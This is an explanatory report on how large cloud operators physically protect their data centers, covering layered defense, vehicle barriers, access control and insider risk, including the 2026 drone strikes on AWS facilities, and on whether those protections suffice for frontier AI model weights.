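# Physical security of large cloud data centers: what operators disclose, and whether it suffices for frontier AI model weights

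## How layered physical defense works in a data center

Data center physical security uses fences, doors, guards, cameras and rules about who may go where to protect computing buildings against people who try to get in, tamper with the machines or carry something out. Many of the largest sites belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) that run cloud computing from very large data centers worldwide. A hyperscaler's customers share the operator's machines. Colocation providers instead rent space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own machines, and a building with several such tenants is called a multi-tenant data center. In both kinds of building, the server racks stand in a room called the data hall. Colocation tenants may share a hall, and in that case CPNI's *The data hall*, a piece of British government guidance, suggests cages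 around a customer's racks as an added layer.

Some of these servers now hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, possibly without its developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Operators designed their buildings to protect ordinary customer data. Whether the same design is enough for weights depends first on what layered defense can do. The clearest theory of layered defense comes from nuclear security.

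### Deter, detect, delay, respond

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* gives guidance for sites that hold nuclear material. It describes a protection system as a combination of people, procedures and equipment with four jobs: to deter, detect, delay and respond.

Deterrence succeeds when potential attackers decide that their chances are too poor or the risk to themselves is too high. It is hard to measure, and the handbook warns against treating the absence of attacks as proof of it. The same caution applies to model weights, because a lack of publicly reported attacks could mean that attackers gave up, never tried, or went unnoticed.

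Detection begins when a sensor trips, an access check finds someone without permission, or a guard reports something odd. It is complete only when someone has assessed the report and judged it genuine, so a camera that nobody watches does not count as detection. Delay is whatever slows the intruder down, usually a physical barrier, which the handbook assumes will eventually give way. Response is the arrival of people who can interrupt the intruder and then stop the attempt for good.

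The data center industry uses much the same vocabulary. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), advises owners to deter, detect and delay forcible attackers. Compass Datacenters, a data center developer, applies the same three tests to every measure it buys, according to its *Taking a proactive approach to data center physical security*. Both documents correctly treat response as something that delay makes possible, but neither includes a separate test for response.

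Layers serve all four functions. An attacker has to get past several measures in sequence, ideally ones that require different methods to defeat, and each layer adds some delay and another chance of detection. The IAEA handbook gives the example of a site whose outer boundary has a fence and a gate and whose inner building has two doors and two walls. An attacker has eight possible routes to the target, and according to the handbook, the whole design is only as effective as its most vulnerable route. Installing a very strong door therefore does little good if an attacker can still break through an ordinary wall beside it.

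These layers defend against people on the ground who want to reach something inside, but doors and badge readers can't stop drones. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that drones hit AWS data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages.

### The timing condition

Detection, delay and response work together only if the intruder still needs more time after the first alarm than the guards need to respond. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compares these two times, both measured from the first alarm. The response time includes the minutes spent assessing the alarm. Delay before the first alarm does not count, because no guards are on the way yet.

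At a hypothetical data center, an intruder must get through five stages, and guards need 5 minutes to arrive.

| Stage | Delay at this stage (minutes) | Delay remaining if the first alarm comes here (minutes) | Do guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Open ground | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Building entrance | 2 | 5 | No |
| Data hall door | 2 | 3 | No |
| Rack | 1 | 1 | No |

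If the alarm comes at the fence, the guards arrive with a minute and a half to spare. With the same barriers and guards, they arrive two minutes late if the first alarm comes at the data hall door, because the 3.5 minutes the intruder spent on the fence, the open ground and the entrance passed before the alarm. An alarm at the building entrance is also too late, because the remaining delay only equals the response time and has to exceed it. The critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still comes early enough, is therefore the open ground between the fence and the building.

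Aragon lists late detection, insufficient delay and slow response as three ways for a system to fail, and an operator could address each. In the example, if guards arrived in 2.5 minutes, they would still be in time even if the intruder were first detected at the data hall door. The same would be true with the original response time if that door held for five minutes instead of two. Delay is also worth more near the target, such as at the rack, than at the edge, because only delay after the alarm gives guards more time to arrive. An extra minute at the fence doesn't help if the intruder is first detected further in.

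Sensors also miss things, and the IAEA handbook handles this with a simple probability. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances that each sensor detects the intruder, counting only sensors placed early enough to satisfy the timing condition. The probability of interruption is then

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose a fence sensor detects 80 percent of intruders, cameras over the open ground detect 90 percent, and the two fail independently. The chance of a timely alarm is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 98 percent. Without the cameras, it falls to 80 percent. A perfect alarm on the data hall door would not raise either figure, because it would sound too late to help.

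The handbook multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards who arrive defeat the intruder. If the guards have a one in two chance, the 98 percent chance of interruption becomes a 49 percent chance of stopping the attack. The guards' chance may be close to one against an opportunist, but it could be low against a trained and well-equipped team, however early the alarm came. Whether a building's security is adequate therefore depends on the attacker.

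The nuclear model needs one adjustment for data. A thief has to carry nuclear material away, so guards can prevent the loss by catching the thief at the gate. Data can leave as a copy, so recovering a stolen drive prevents the loss only if nobody has already copied its contents. One usable copy of model weights is enough for the theft to succeed. Guards therefore have to stop the thief before the weights are copied, which may happen before the thief tries to leave.

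### Insiders

The calculation so far assumes an intruder who forces a way in from outside, but an insider already has permission to enter. The IAEA's 2020 guide to insider threats lists three advantages that insiders may have over outsiders: access to places and systems, authority over other people, and knowledge of how the site works. Its definition of an insider includes contractors, vendors, inspectors and first responders if they have authorized access.

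The delays in the table shrink to almost nothing for a technician whose badge opens every door, and no alarm goes off from which to measure the time left to respond. Taller fences and faster guards therefore don't help against this technician. The IAEA guide acknowledges that the idea of a path or a timeline may not be relevant to insiders at all, because they can spread their actions over a long period and in no predictable order.

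Google and AWS, however, grant access layer by layer. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), written after a visit, explains that someone cleared for Google's second layer cannot go on to the third. AWS grants the right to enter each layer only for a specific need, according to its *Infrastructure Layer*. The timing condition therefore applies to employees from the first door they are not permitted to open. In the illustrative building, an employee who may enter the building but not the data hall sets off the first alarm at the data hall door, when only 3 minutes of delay remain and guards take 5 minutes to respond. A site concerned about insiders would want guards much closer to the hall than the fence calculation suggests, or a much stronger door.

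Other measures are needed for people with legitimate access to the hall itself. The IAEA handbook mentions trustworthiness programs and a two-person rule, under which nobody enters a sensitive area alone. NPSA recommends a second approach against espionage, with barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible. This approach emphasizes detection over delay because a spy measures success differently from a burglar. NPSA notes that concentrating protection on the asset also helps against insiders. Model weights could be stolen through a break-in, espionage or an inside job, so a building that holds them would need both approaches.

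### How Google, AWS and Microsoft name their layers

All three hyperscalers publish a layered scheme. The first column comes from Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security*, the second from AWS's overview of its data centers, and the third from a Microsoft blog post on the physical security of Azure, its cloud service.

| Order | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
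| 1 | Property boundaries | Perimeter | Access approval before arrival |
| 2 | Secure perimeter | Infrastructure | Facility perimeter |
| 3 | Building access | Data | Building perimeter |
| 4 | Security operations center | Environmental | Inside the building |
| 5 | Data center floor | | Data center floor |
| 6 | Crusher room | | |

The rows do not correspond, and having six layers rather than four does not show that a defense is better. Google's fourth layer is the room from which security staff monitor the site, and its sixth is where the company destroys old storage devices. Neither is a barrier between an intruder and the servers. Microsoft's first layer is an approval process. AWS's fourth, the *Environmental Layer*, covers floods, fire, backup sites and sustainability, not intruders. Counting only the boundaries between the street and the servers, Google and Microsoft have about four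 each and AWS has three. Even that difference may be one of naming, since Google counts the property-line fence and the anti-climb fence behind it as separate layers.

AWS has described its sites in terms closer to the nuclear model. Darrow (2015), in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?*, reported a conference talk in which Jerry Hunter, then the company's vice president of infrastructure, described three nested perimeters. The first was a fence, the second enclosed equipment such as chillers and switchboards, and the third enclosed the data halls. Hunter also mentioned monitored sensors between the perimeters, the right place for detecting people early.

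Operators currently disclose a fair amount about detection. Door alarms at AWS go straight to a security operations center staffed around the clock, according to AWS's *Data Center Controls*. Microsoft's documentation on physical access describes a system that brings up live video when a door alarm sounds, and a supervisor who uses nearby cameras to guide the responder. This should shorten response time by speeding up the assessment of the alarm.

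None of these accounts gives a figure for how long a barrier holds or how soon guards arrive. Compass Datacenters comes closest, claiming that its motion-activated cameras trigger a response in less time than an intruder takes to get through the fence. But the defense depends on when guards arrive, and they may still be several minutes away when the response is triggered. The descriptions are also generic. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* notes that features vary by location, so a reader cannot assume that any particular building has all of them. The public descriptions show that operators perform all the functions, but not whether guards at a given site would reach an intruder in time.

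### Three grades of evidence

Claims about data center security differ a good deal in how much weight they can bear, and it helps to keep three grades apart.

An operator's public statements are the weakest kind of positive evidence, and everything in the table of layers comes from them. These statements are probably accurate, since large customers rely on them, but the operator chooses what to describe and how precisely.

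A claim carries more weight once an outside auditor has tested it. AWS's *Data Layer* reports that external auditors check more than 2,600 requirements a year, but it does not separate physical controls from others. Depending on the program, auditors may interview staff, watch camera feeds, observe entrances and examine access control devices. Microsoft reports both internal and third-party audits of its data centers, and only the third-party ones belong in this grade. These descriptions of audits are themselves operators' statements. The actual evidence is the auditor's report, and what it establishes depends on what the auditor tested. Confirming that a door alarm works verifies one part of the detection function. Timing how long guards take to reach the door after the alarm would be a different test, closer to the performance testing that the IAEA handbook ranks as the most important source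 of information on whether a system works.

The remaining facts, including the delay and response times on which the timing condition depends, are not public for the operators described here. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since the IAEA handbook notes that withholding details of a protection system can itself deter attackers. An undisclosed control may still exist, but outsiders cannot count it in the operator's favor. Customers may be able to learn more, because NPSA advises that they receive security details under a non-disclosure agreement when they are choosing a data center. An AI developer choosing one to hold its weights could then ask the operator for its delay and response times, and for the tests behind them.

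## Fences, vehicle barriers and gates

An operator has its best chance of spotting an intruder early in the area between the property line and the building wall, and it also has to stop a truck attack there. Google, Microsoft and AWS all publicly describe this area, in varying detail.

### What the operators disclose

Google marks its boundary with signs and a fence. Further in, it has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal cameras, and guards who patrol day and night. The signs make it harder for a trespasser to claim to be lost, though they don't slow anyone down. The thermal cameras detect heat instead of visible light, so they work in the dark. Their views overlap, so a single failed camera need not leave a gap.

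Microsoft surrounds its sites with tall steel and concrete fences, lights the exterior around the clock and sends everyone through a defined access point. This leaves guards with fewer places to check, but the gate must open repeatedly to let people through. Bollards, sturdy posts that block vehicles, help protect the building. Cameras cover the entrance gates, parking areas, perimeter doors and loading areas, and Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law dictates otherwise.

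Security measures at AWS vary by site and may include guards, fencing, video and intrusion detection. Security officers staff the entry gates, and supervisors use cameras to monitor both the officers and the visitors. Monitoring the officers is sensible because they are also insiders.

AWS does not mention vehicle barriers in its current description of the perimeter. In the 2015 conference talk that Darrow reported, its vice president of infrastructure said the outermost fence was either crash-rated or backed by Jersey barriers, the concrete dividers common on highways. AWS may well still build its fences this way, but an eleven-year-old talk is weak evidence about a site that opened last year.

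### How a vehicle barrier earns its rating

A "crash-rated" barrier has been rated in a standard crash test, which in the United States is usually F2656, from the standards organization ASTM. Under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Crash Testing of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2023), a laboratory crashes a vehicle into the barrier at a right angle and measures how far the vehicle penetrates. The rating combines the vehicle's class, its speed and that distance.

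In the barrier rating M50 P1, the M stands for a standard test truck of 6,800 kg, and the 50 for a nominal speed of 50 miles per hour. P1 means that the truck got no more than 1 meter past the barrier's front edge. A P2 rating allows up to 7 meters, and P3 up to 30. For trucks, the laboratory measures to the front of the cargo bed instead of the bumper, because that is where a bomb would probably be.

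How much penetration an operator can accept depends on how far the building stands behind the barrier. The US State Department, which published the first version of the test in 1985, stopped accepting penetration above 1 meter in 2003 because its sites had too little room. A data center on a large campus may have more room, so a P3 barrier could be good enough if the halls stand hundreds of meters back, but it would be a poor choice 20 meters from a wall.

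Speed matters more than it might seem to, because a vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

At 30 miles per hour, or 13.41 meters per second, the 6,800 kg truck has a kinetic energy of ½ × 6,800 × 13.41², or about 0.61 megajoules (MJ). At 50 miles per hour, or 22.35 meters per second, it has about 1.70 MJ, which makes the faster test nearly three times as severe.

| Test vehicle | Mass (kg) | Energy at 30 mph (MJ) | Energy at 50 mph (MJ) |
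|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Pickup truck | 2,270 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Standard test truck | 6,800 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Heavy goods vehicle | 29,500 | 2.65 | 7.37 |

(Readers who check these numbers against the 2023 edition should use its foot-kips column, since the values in its kilojoule column are ten times too small.)

A heavy goods vehicle at 30 miles per hour carries more kinetic energy than the standard truck at 50, so a speed means little without the vehicle class. Bends in the approach road that force a truck to slow from 50 to 30 miles per hour remove 64 percent of its energy before it reaches the barrier.

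For a rating, ASTM requires a test of only one specimen at one point of impact, and it cautions that a barrier may perform differently in other soil or on other terrain. An old P1 rating is also not quite equivalent to a new one, because laboratories used to measure penetration from the back of the barrier and now measure it from the front.

Operators can choose from many rated products. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *DoD Anti-Ram Vehicle Barrier List* (2022) has 36 pages and lists bollards, beams, nets and gates, including an M50 P1 gate that spans a 20-foot opening. The Corps checks the test reports but does not endorse the products or confirm that they suit a given site.

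None of the three hyperscalers gives a crash rating when describing its perimeter. Google's "vehicle crash barrier" could therefore be one that stops a pickup at 30 miles per hour or one that stops a loaded dump truck at 50, an impact with 36 times as much energy. Operators have a reason to keep each site's exact rating private, because an attacker could use it to work out how large a truck to bring. That reason is weaker for a company-wide minimum, which would let customers compare operators without revealing any one building's exact rating.

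Even the best barrier gives model weights only limited protection. It keeps a bomb away from the wall and slows thieves by forcing them to cross the open ground on foot. Under the timing condition, that extra time helps only if something at the fence has already raised the alarm, so outdoor cameras and sensors probably matter at least as much as the barrier in protecting against theft.

### Utility lines and construction crews

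A fence doesn't protect the infrastructure outside it. An analysis published by the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, notes that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines, which an enemy can attack separately. Ali, a newspaper columnist in Trinidad and Tobago, wrote that Russian attacks had destroyed roughly half of Ukraine's generating capacity by June 2024 and directly caused widespread data center outages. Stronger fences around the data centers would not have prevented those outages. Backup generators help during a power cut, but they don't replace a severed data line.

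Construction brings strangers and heavy vehicles inside the fence with permission. AI campuses are so large that companies open them in stages. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were due online in 2026, with the other 800 to follow.

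On a campus like this, builders and their deliveries have to come through the outer gate every day, so an unfamiliar person seen on a camera at the property line is no longer likely to be an intruder. The vehicle barrier also loses much of its value, because ASTM's heavy goods vehicle is a dump truck, and dump trucks are common on building sites.

The obvious remedy is a second full perimeter between the live halls and the construction, with its own detection, vehicle barriers and guarded gate. It would have to move as each new hall opened. It would also be closer to the servers than the outer fence, so guards would have less time to respond after the first alarm. Google, Microsoft and AWS do not explain in their perimeter descriptions how they separate live halls from construction.

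### Drone strikes on cloud facilities in the Gulf

A ground perimeter offers no protection from the air. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in March 2026. Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli military campaign.

In its first statement, on March 1, AWS said only that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A day later AWS blamed drones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Drones had hit two buildings in the UAE directly, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there.

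The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. At the first site, the fire department shut off the outside power and the generators while it fought the fire, so the generators could not provide backup power.

AWS plans for the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers set apart from one another but within 100 kilometers. If one zone fails, the others should carry on. In the UAE, the strikes impaired two of the three zones. The third kept operating, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two, according to a copy of AWS's status updates on Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. This separation works well against a fire or a local power failure but less well in a war, because an enemy can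 choose to hit several zones in the same week.

Early in March, Chan thought the disruption looked localized and limited, although AWS was already warning of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, and Amazon urged customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

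On September 15 AWS acknowledged that some data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the company could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain was more than AWS's redundancy could withstand. Most customers had moved by then, some using backups. AWS is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE.

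Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). An Iranian news agency made a similar claim about the Bahrain site. AWS declined to comment on that claim, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), and it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

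A reported hit on an Oracle data center in Dubai is much less certain. The Modern War Institute's analysis includes the site among those damaged, but Dubai's media office denied Iranian reports that Iran had targeted it, according to Airwars. The office then confirmed a minor incident in which debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, The Tribune's *UAE* reported, but that does not establish damage to a data center.

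Commentators also disagree about how new such attacks are. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, called the strikes the first deliberate wartime attack by a country on commercial data centers. But Ali wrote that Russia had already fired missiles at Ukrainian data centers, and Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, listed attacks in both Russia and Ukraine. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes the narrower and safer claim that nobody had previously used physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

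The strikes are already changing plans for new sites. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the UAE will probably spread the later phases of its AI campus across several locations. They said officials are also considering underground halls, and that the redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details against security, resilience and operational standards.

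Data centers in the United States are much farther from any current war, and according to the Modern War Institute article, their location should protect them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reported that earlier drone scares had exposed poor countermeasures in American suburbs.

### Destruction is a different threat from theft

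The Gulf strikes cut customers off from their data and destroyed some of it, but none of these accounts reports that anyone stole data. Theft of model weights harms a developer differently, because the developer keeps its copy and may not notice that someone else has one.

The remedies for destruction and theft conflict. A developer that stores its weights in several distant regions can keep operating after losing a building or even a whole region. But a thief needs only one copy, so each extra site is another place to defend. Blast-resistant concrete and air defenses might have kept AWS's halls running in March, but they would do little against a spy or a dishonest technician.

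An attack meant to disrupt a data center's service can also create an opening for theft. After a strike, firefighters and repair crews have to enter the building, the power may be off, and some drives may still be readable. An operator that holds model weights would need to keep guarding a wrecked data hall until it had recovered or destroyed every drive inside.

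## Who may enter the building, and how they are checked

Fences and vehicle barriers keep out people with no reason to be at a data center, but technicians, contractors, auditors and delivery drivers need to get in. The operator has to decide in advance which of them may enter, how far they may go and when their permission ends.

Anyone who wants to enter the data center requests access and gives a business reason, and a person responsible for the area approves the request for a limited time. Guards and electronic readers check identities at the entrance and again at inner doors. Permissions end when they expire or the operator revokes them, and a periodic review catches any that should have ended but didn't. Approval is the critical step because an electronic reader can confirm that someone has permission, but not that they should have it.

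### One technician's visit to a Microsoft data center

Of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft publishes the most detailed entry procedure. Suppose one of its technicians, who normally works elsewhere, has to replace a faulty network switch in a server room.

A technician submits a request with a business justification. If Microsoft employees approve it, the technician may enter only the part of the building that the job requires, according to Microsoft's *Azure layered approach to physical security*. A Datacenter Management team decides on requests, tracks them in a ticketing system, and renews access only if the need continues, according to Microsoft's current documentation. Microsoft's *Datacenter asset management* states that the team must also approve test equipment for the job.

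At the site, staff verify the technician's identity and issue or activate a badge. To go beyond the guarded entrance, the technician must pass two-factor authentication that includes a biometric. The technician can then enter only the approved area, and only during the approved time. Areas that Microsoft considers highly sensitive require another two-factor check.

The technician goes through a full-body metal screening at the server room and may bring in only approved devices. Guards repeat the screening when the technician leaves the room, and everyone passes a final checkpoint before leaving the building. The system logs entries and exits, so an investigator can later compare the technician's movements with the original request.

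The technician may still have permission to return. Microsoft removes it immediately if the technician leaves the company or transfers, and the management team reviews everyone's access each quarter. But if the technician keeps the same job and stops working on that site's switches, nothing triggers immediate removal. The permission could then last until its time limit or the next review, which may be three months away. Microsoft doesn't publish typical time limits, so outsiders can't tell which usually comes first.

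### Where AWS and Google differ

AWS and Google follow much the same cycle. The table's AWS column comes from AWS's published list of data center controls. The Google column comes from Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, which is part of Google's contract with its cloud customers.

| Step | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves staff access | Datacenter Management team | Authorized personnel | The requester's manager and the data center director |
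| What ends access | Time limit, departure or transfer | Time limit or departure | Not stated |
| Review of existing access | Quarterly | Regular, interval not stated | Not stated |
| How long camera recordings last | At least 90 days, unless local law differs | As law and compliance rules require | Up to 30 days |

Google's manager is likely to know whether the job needs doing, and its director is likely to know who ought to be in the building. At AWS, the reviewers include an area access manager, who also routinely checks staff lists. An employee without a continuing need for access has to go through the visitor process. According to AWS's *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data*, different people request and approve access, so a dishonest employee can't approve their own visit.

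An approved AWS employee applies for access on behalf of outside workers and supplies the justification, so someone inside the company is answerable for the visit. AWS automatically revokes its own employees' access when Amazon's personnel system records their departure. A contractor's employer may keep its own personnel records, so the expiry date on the access request is probably the more important safeguard for contractors. In GovCloud, its US government cloud, AWS admits only employees whose US citizenship it has validated.

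Google's procedure is somewhat more credible because it is a contractual commitment, although it is still the company's own account. Google also keeps some servers in other companies' buildings, where Google Cloud runs its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors in addition to the building operator's. An error on the operator's access list should therefore not by itself let someone reach Google's machines.

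### Zones as separate permissions

Google and AWS require separate permission for each zone. AWS has a mandatory authorization procedure for the rooms that hold customer data. In effect, the access system stores a list of each person's permitted zones and the date each permission expires, and the reader at each door checks that list for its zone.

Requiring separate permission to enter the site, the building and the data hall limits how many people can touch a server. Suppose 400 people may enter a site, but only 150 of them may enter the building and only 40 the data hall. If a drive goes missing from the hall, investigators can start with 40 names instead of 400. A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit would also have fewer useful targets.

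Restricting who may enter a server hall helps less if managers grant access broadly for convenience. Microsoft has separate teams for the servers and for the power and cooling equipment, which should make it easier to limit the number of people allowed into a hall. Cleaners, fire inspectors and cooling engineers may still have good reasons to enter.

Google's loading dock belongs to the same layer as the building entrance, but walls isolate it from the rest of the data center, so drivers can deliver servers without getting near the ones already running. Trucks need approval to enter, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves, according to Wong.

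### What a badge, a PIN and a biometric each prove

A working badge reader can still create a false record, because it cannot tell who is holding the badge. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* covers the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he asked a former intern to swipe his badge at a Google office while he was away. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Ding was in China at the time and that Google officials later found the swipe on surveillance footage.

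Requiring a PIN with a badge helps if the badge is lost, but not if the owner lends it, because the owner can share the PIN too.

A biometric, such as an iris or fingerprint scan, is much harder to lend than a badge, but the check can be wrong. The scanner compares a new scan with a stored template and accepts any match that is close enough. A stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more staff. An operator can cancel a badge immediately but can't replace a fingerprint that someone has copied.

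Operators combine these checks because they fail in different ways. A badge can also make a biometric more reliable by identifying the one template that the scanner should use. Suppose the scanner wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of people, and 1,000 people are on file. An impostor with a stolen badge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the badge owner's template. If the scanner instead searched the whole file, the chance of at least one false match, assuming independent comparisons, would be

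P(false match) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is about 1 in 100, and the impostor would not even need a badge.

Google uses ID badges and iris scans at the building entrance and requires multiple factors again for the server floor. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach the data hall, and lists biometrics among the company's entry controls. If both checks use the same badge and the same biometric, the second adds little protection against an impostor who has already passed the first. It helps more against someone who slipped through the first door behind a colleague, or an employee who is allowed in the building but not the hall.

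Mechanical keys are harder to manage because the operator can't switch them off. Microsoft stores its keys in an electronic system that a security officer opens with a badge and a PIN. It matches each key to the borrower's badge. Staff audit the keys daily and may not take them off site. If someone loses one, Microsoft may have to rekey anything from a single rack to the whole facility.

Good equipment can also fail if it is badly installed. *PACS 800-53 Overlay*, a US government document on electronic access systems, cites a Government Accountability Office report on federal buildings as evidence that agencies had widely misconfigured certified products. The document does not cover the hyperscalers, and they may well do better, but a certified reader does not guarantee that the access system works.

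### Vestibules and doors that admit one person

Even a perfect reader can't stop a second person from following someone through the open door, which security staff call tailgating or piggybacking. The usual remedy is an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors that admits people one at a time. The second door stays locked while the system verifies the person inside, so the vestibule can also hold someone who fails the check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes vestibules in its catalog of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PE-3(8) Access Control Vestibules*.

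Google's version is a tubular doorway called a circle lock. According to Wong, a person swipes a badge and steps into the tube, which has room for one person and checks their badge and eyes before letting them through. Similarly, a gate has to close behind one vehicle before the next can badge in. Google has used circle locks for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE (2016) described them, along with metal detectors and a security corridor in front of the server floor.

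Microsoft and AWS do not mention vestibules in their descriptions of entry. AWS requires each person to authenticate on the way in and badge on the way out, and it relies on door alarms that sound if someone forces a server room door, holds it open, enters without authenticating, or badges out improperly. Someone who follows a colleague inside creates no entry record, so the system can still detect that person at the exit, but by then the intruder may already have copied something.

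*UFC 4-021-02NF*, an older US military design guide, recommends vestibules or guard-controlled entrances where tailgating is a serious concern, because turnstiles are easy to defeat. It also warns that vestibules may slow entry. If each person takes 15 seconds, a shift of 100 people needs 25 minutes to pass through one vestibule. The delay is easier to accept at the data hall door, which fewer people use.

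### Escorts and security operations centers

Visitors at Microsoft sign a non-disclosure agreement, get management approval in advance and show identification on arrival. They receive a badge marked "Escort Only," which gives them no access of their own. If a visitor takes the badge home, it expires within 24 hours. The escort is a Microsoft employee or someone management has authorized, and a supervisor in the control room also follows the visit on camera. AWS escorts visitors continually. Google's contract terms require advance approval for each internal area a visitor wants to see, but do not mention escorts.

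An escort needs to understand the visitor's work, because a guard who sees a specialist at the correct rack may not know whether the specialist is repairing the machine or copying from it. Phones pose a simpler version of this problem. Microsoft lets visitors use them only for emergency calls and notes, and forbids taking photos or plugging a phone into a device, but someone still has to notice whether a visitor is typing a note or taking a picture.

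Staff at Microsoft's on-site security operations center watch the doors and cameras, dispatch guards, and store temporary badges, which they count at the start and end of each shift. After a security event, staff write a report in which they try to identify the root cause. According to Google Cloud, Google's on-site security staff patrol inside and outside the building, and the company logs and investigates failed access attempts.

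AWS supports its on-site guards with centers around the world that track access and can revoke permissions. A remote center can cancel a badge even if the local guards are compromised or overwhelmed, but it depends on a working communications link and on local staff to go to the door.

### What the operators do not disclose

The public accounts don't state the error rates of biometric readers or how often someone gets through a door without permission in a test. They also don't state how many people can enter a particular data hall or what share of them are contractors.

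Google provides the only rough figure for how many people may enter. SiliconANGLE reported in 2016 that less than 1 percent of Google's employees had permission to enter its data centers, and Wong used the same percentage in the title of her 2020 article. That could still be a lot of people, since 1 percent of 100,000 employees is 1,000. The figure excludes contractors and does not show how many people can enter any one building.

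Customers can learn more from audits. According to AWS's *SOC FAQs*, AWS shares its detailed SOC 1 and SOC 2 audit reports under a non-disclosure agreement and publishes only a summary, SOC 3. An AI developer could also ask an operator how many people can enter the hall that will hold its weights. That number would be of little use to an attacker, so the operator has no strong reason to refuse.

### The authorized person with bad intent

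Entry checks can all work as designed and still admit a thief who is authorized to enter. Ding, then a Google engineer, had legitimate access to confidential material because his job was to develop software for Google's supercomputing data centers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Better door checks would not have stopped him, because he took the files over the network.

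Operators first try to avoid hiring people who might abuse their access. AWS bases the depth of an employee's background check on their position and level of access, where the law allows. Google promises in its contract to run "reasonably appropriate" checks within local law, which is a fairly loose commitment. Microsoft says its security officers undergo rigorous checks. These checks cover a person's past, so they offer little protection if someone later recruits or blackmails the employee.

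A more promising approach is to separate the people who can touch machines from those who can log in to them. Microsoft prohibits anyone inside its data centers from logging in to the infrastructure or customer data of Microsoft 365, its office software service. A dishonest technician would then need a second role or an accomplice. Microsoft's statement applies this rule only to Microsoft 365 and does not extend it to AI developers' machines on Azure. AWS says its staff cannot log in to customers' virtual servers.

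Operators also look for suspicious behavior. Microsoft analyzes access records for anomalies, and AWS compares door records with computer records "on an as-needed basis," which probably means only after somebody becomes suspicious. Ding's case shows why a routine comparison would be better. If he used his work account from China on a day when his badge opened a door in the United States, an automatic check could have flagged the contradiction immediately.

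Camera footage may be deleted before a theft is discovered, which matters especially for model weights because their theft can easily go unnoticed. According to Fortune, Google officials learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a Chinese company's chief executive, about eight months after his uploads ended. If a data center technician had copied files in person and escaped notice for as long, Google's recordings, which are kept for 30 days, would be gone, and Microsoft's might be too.

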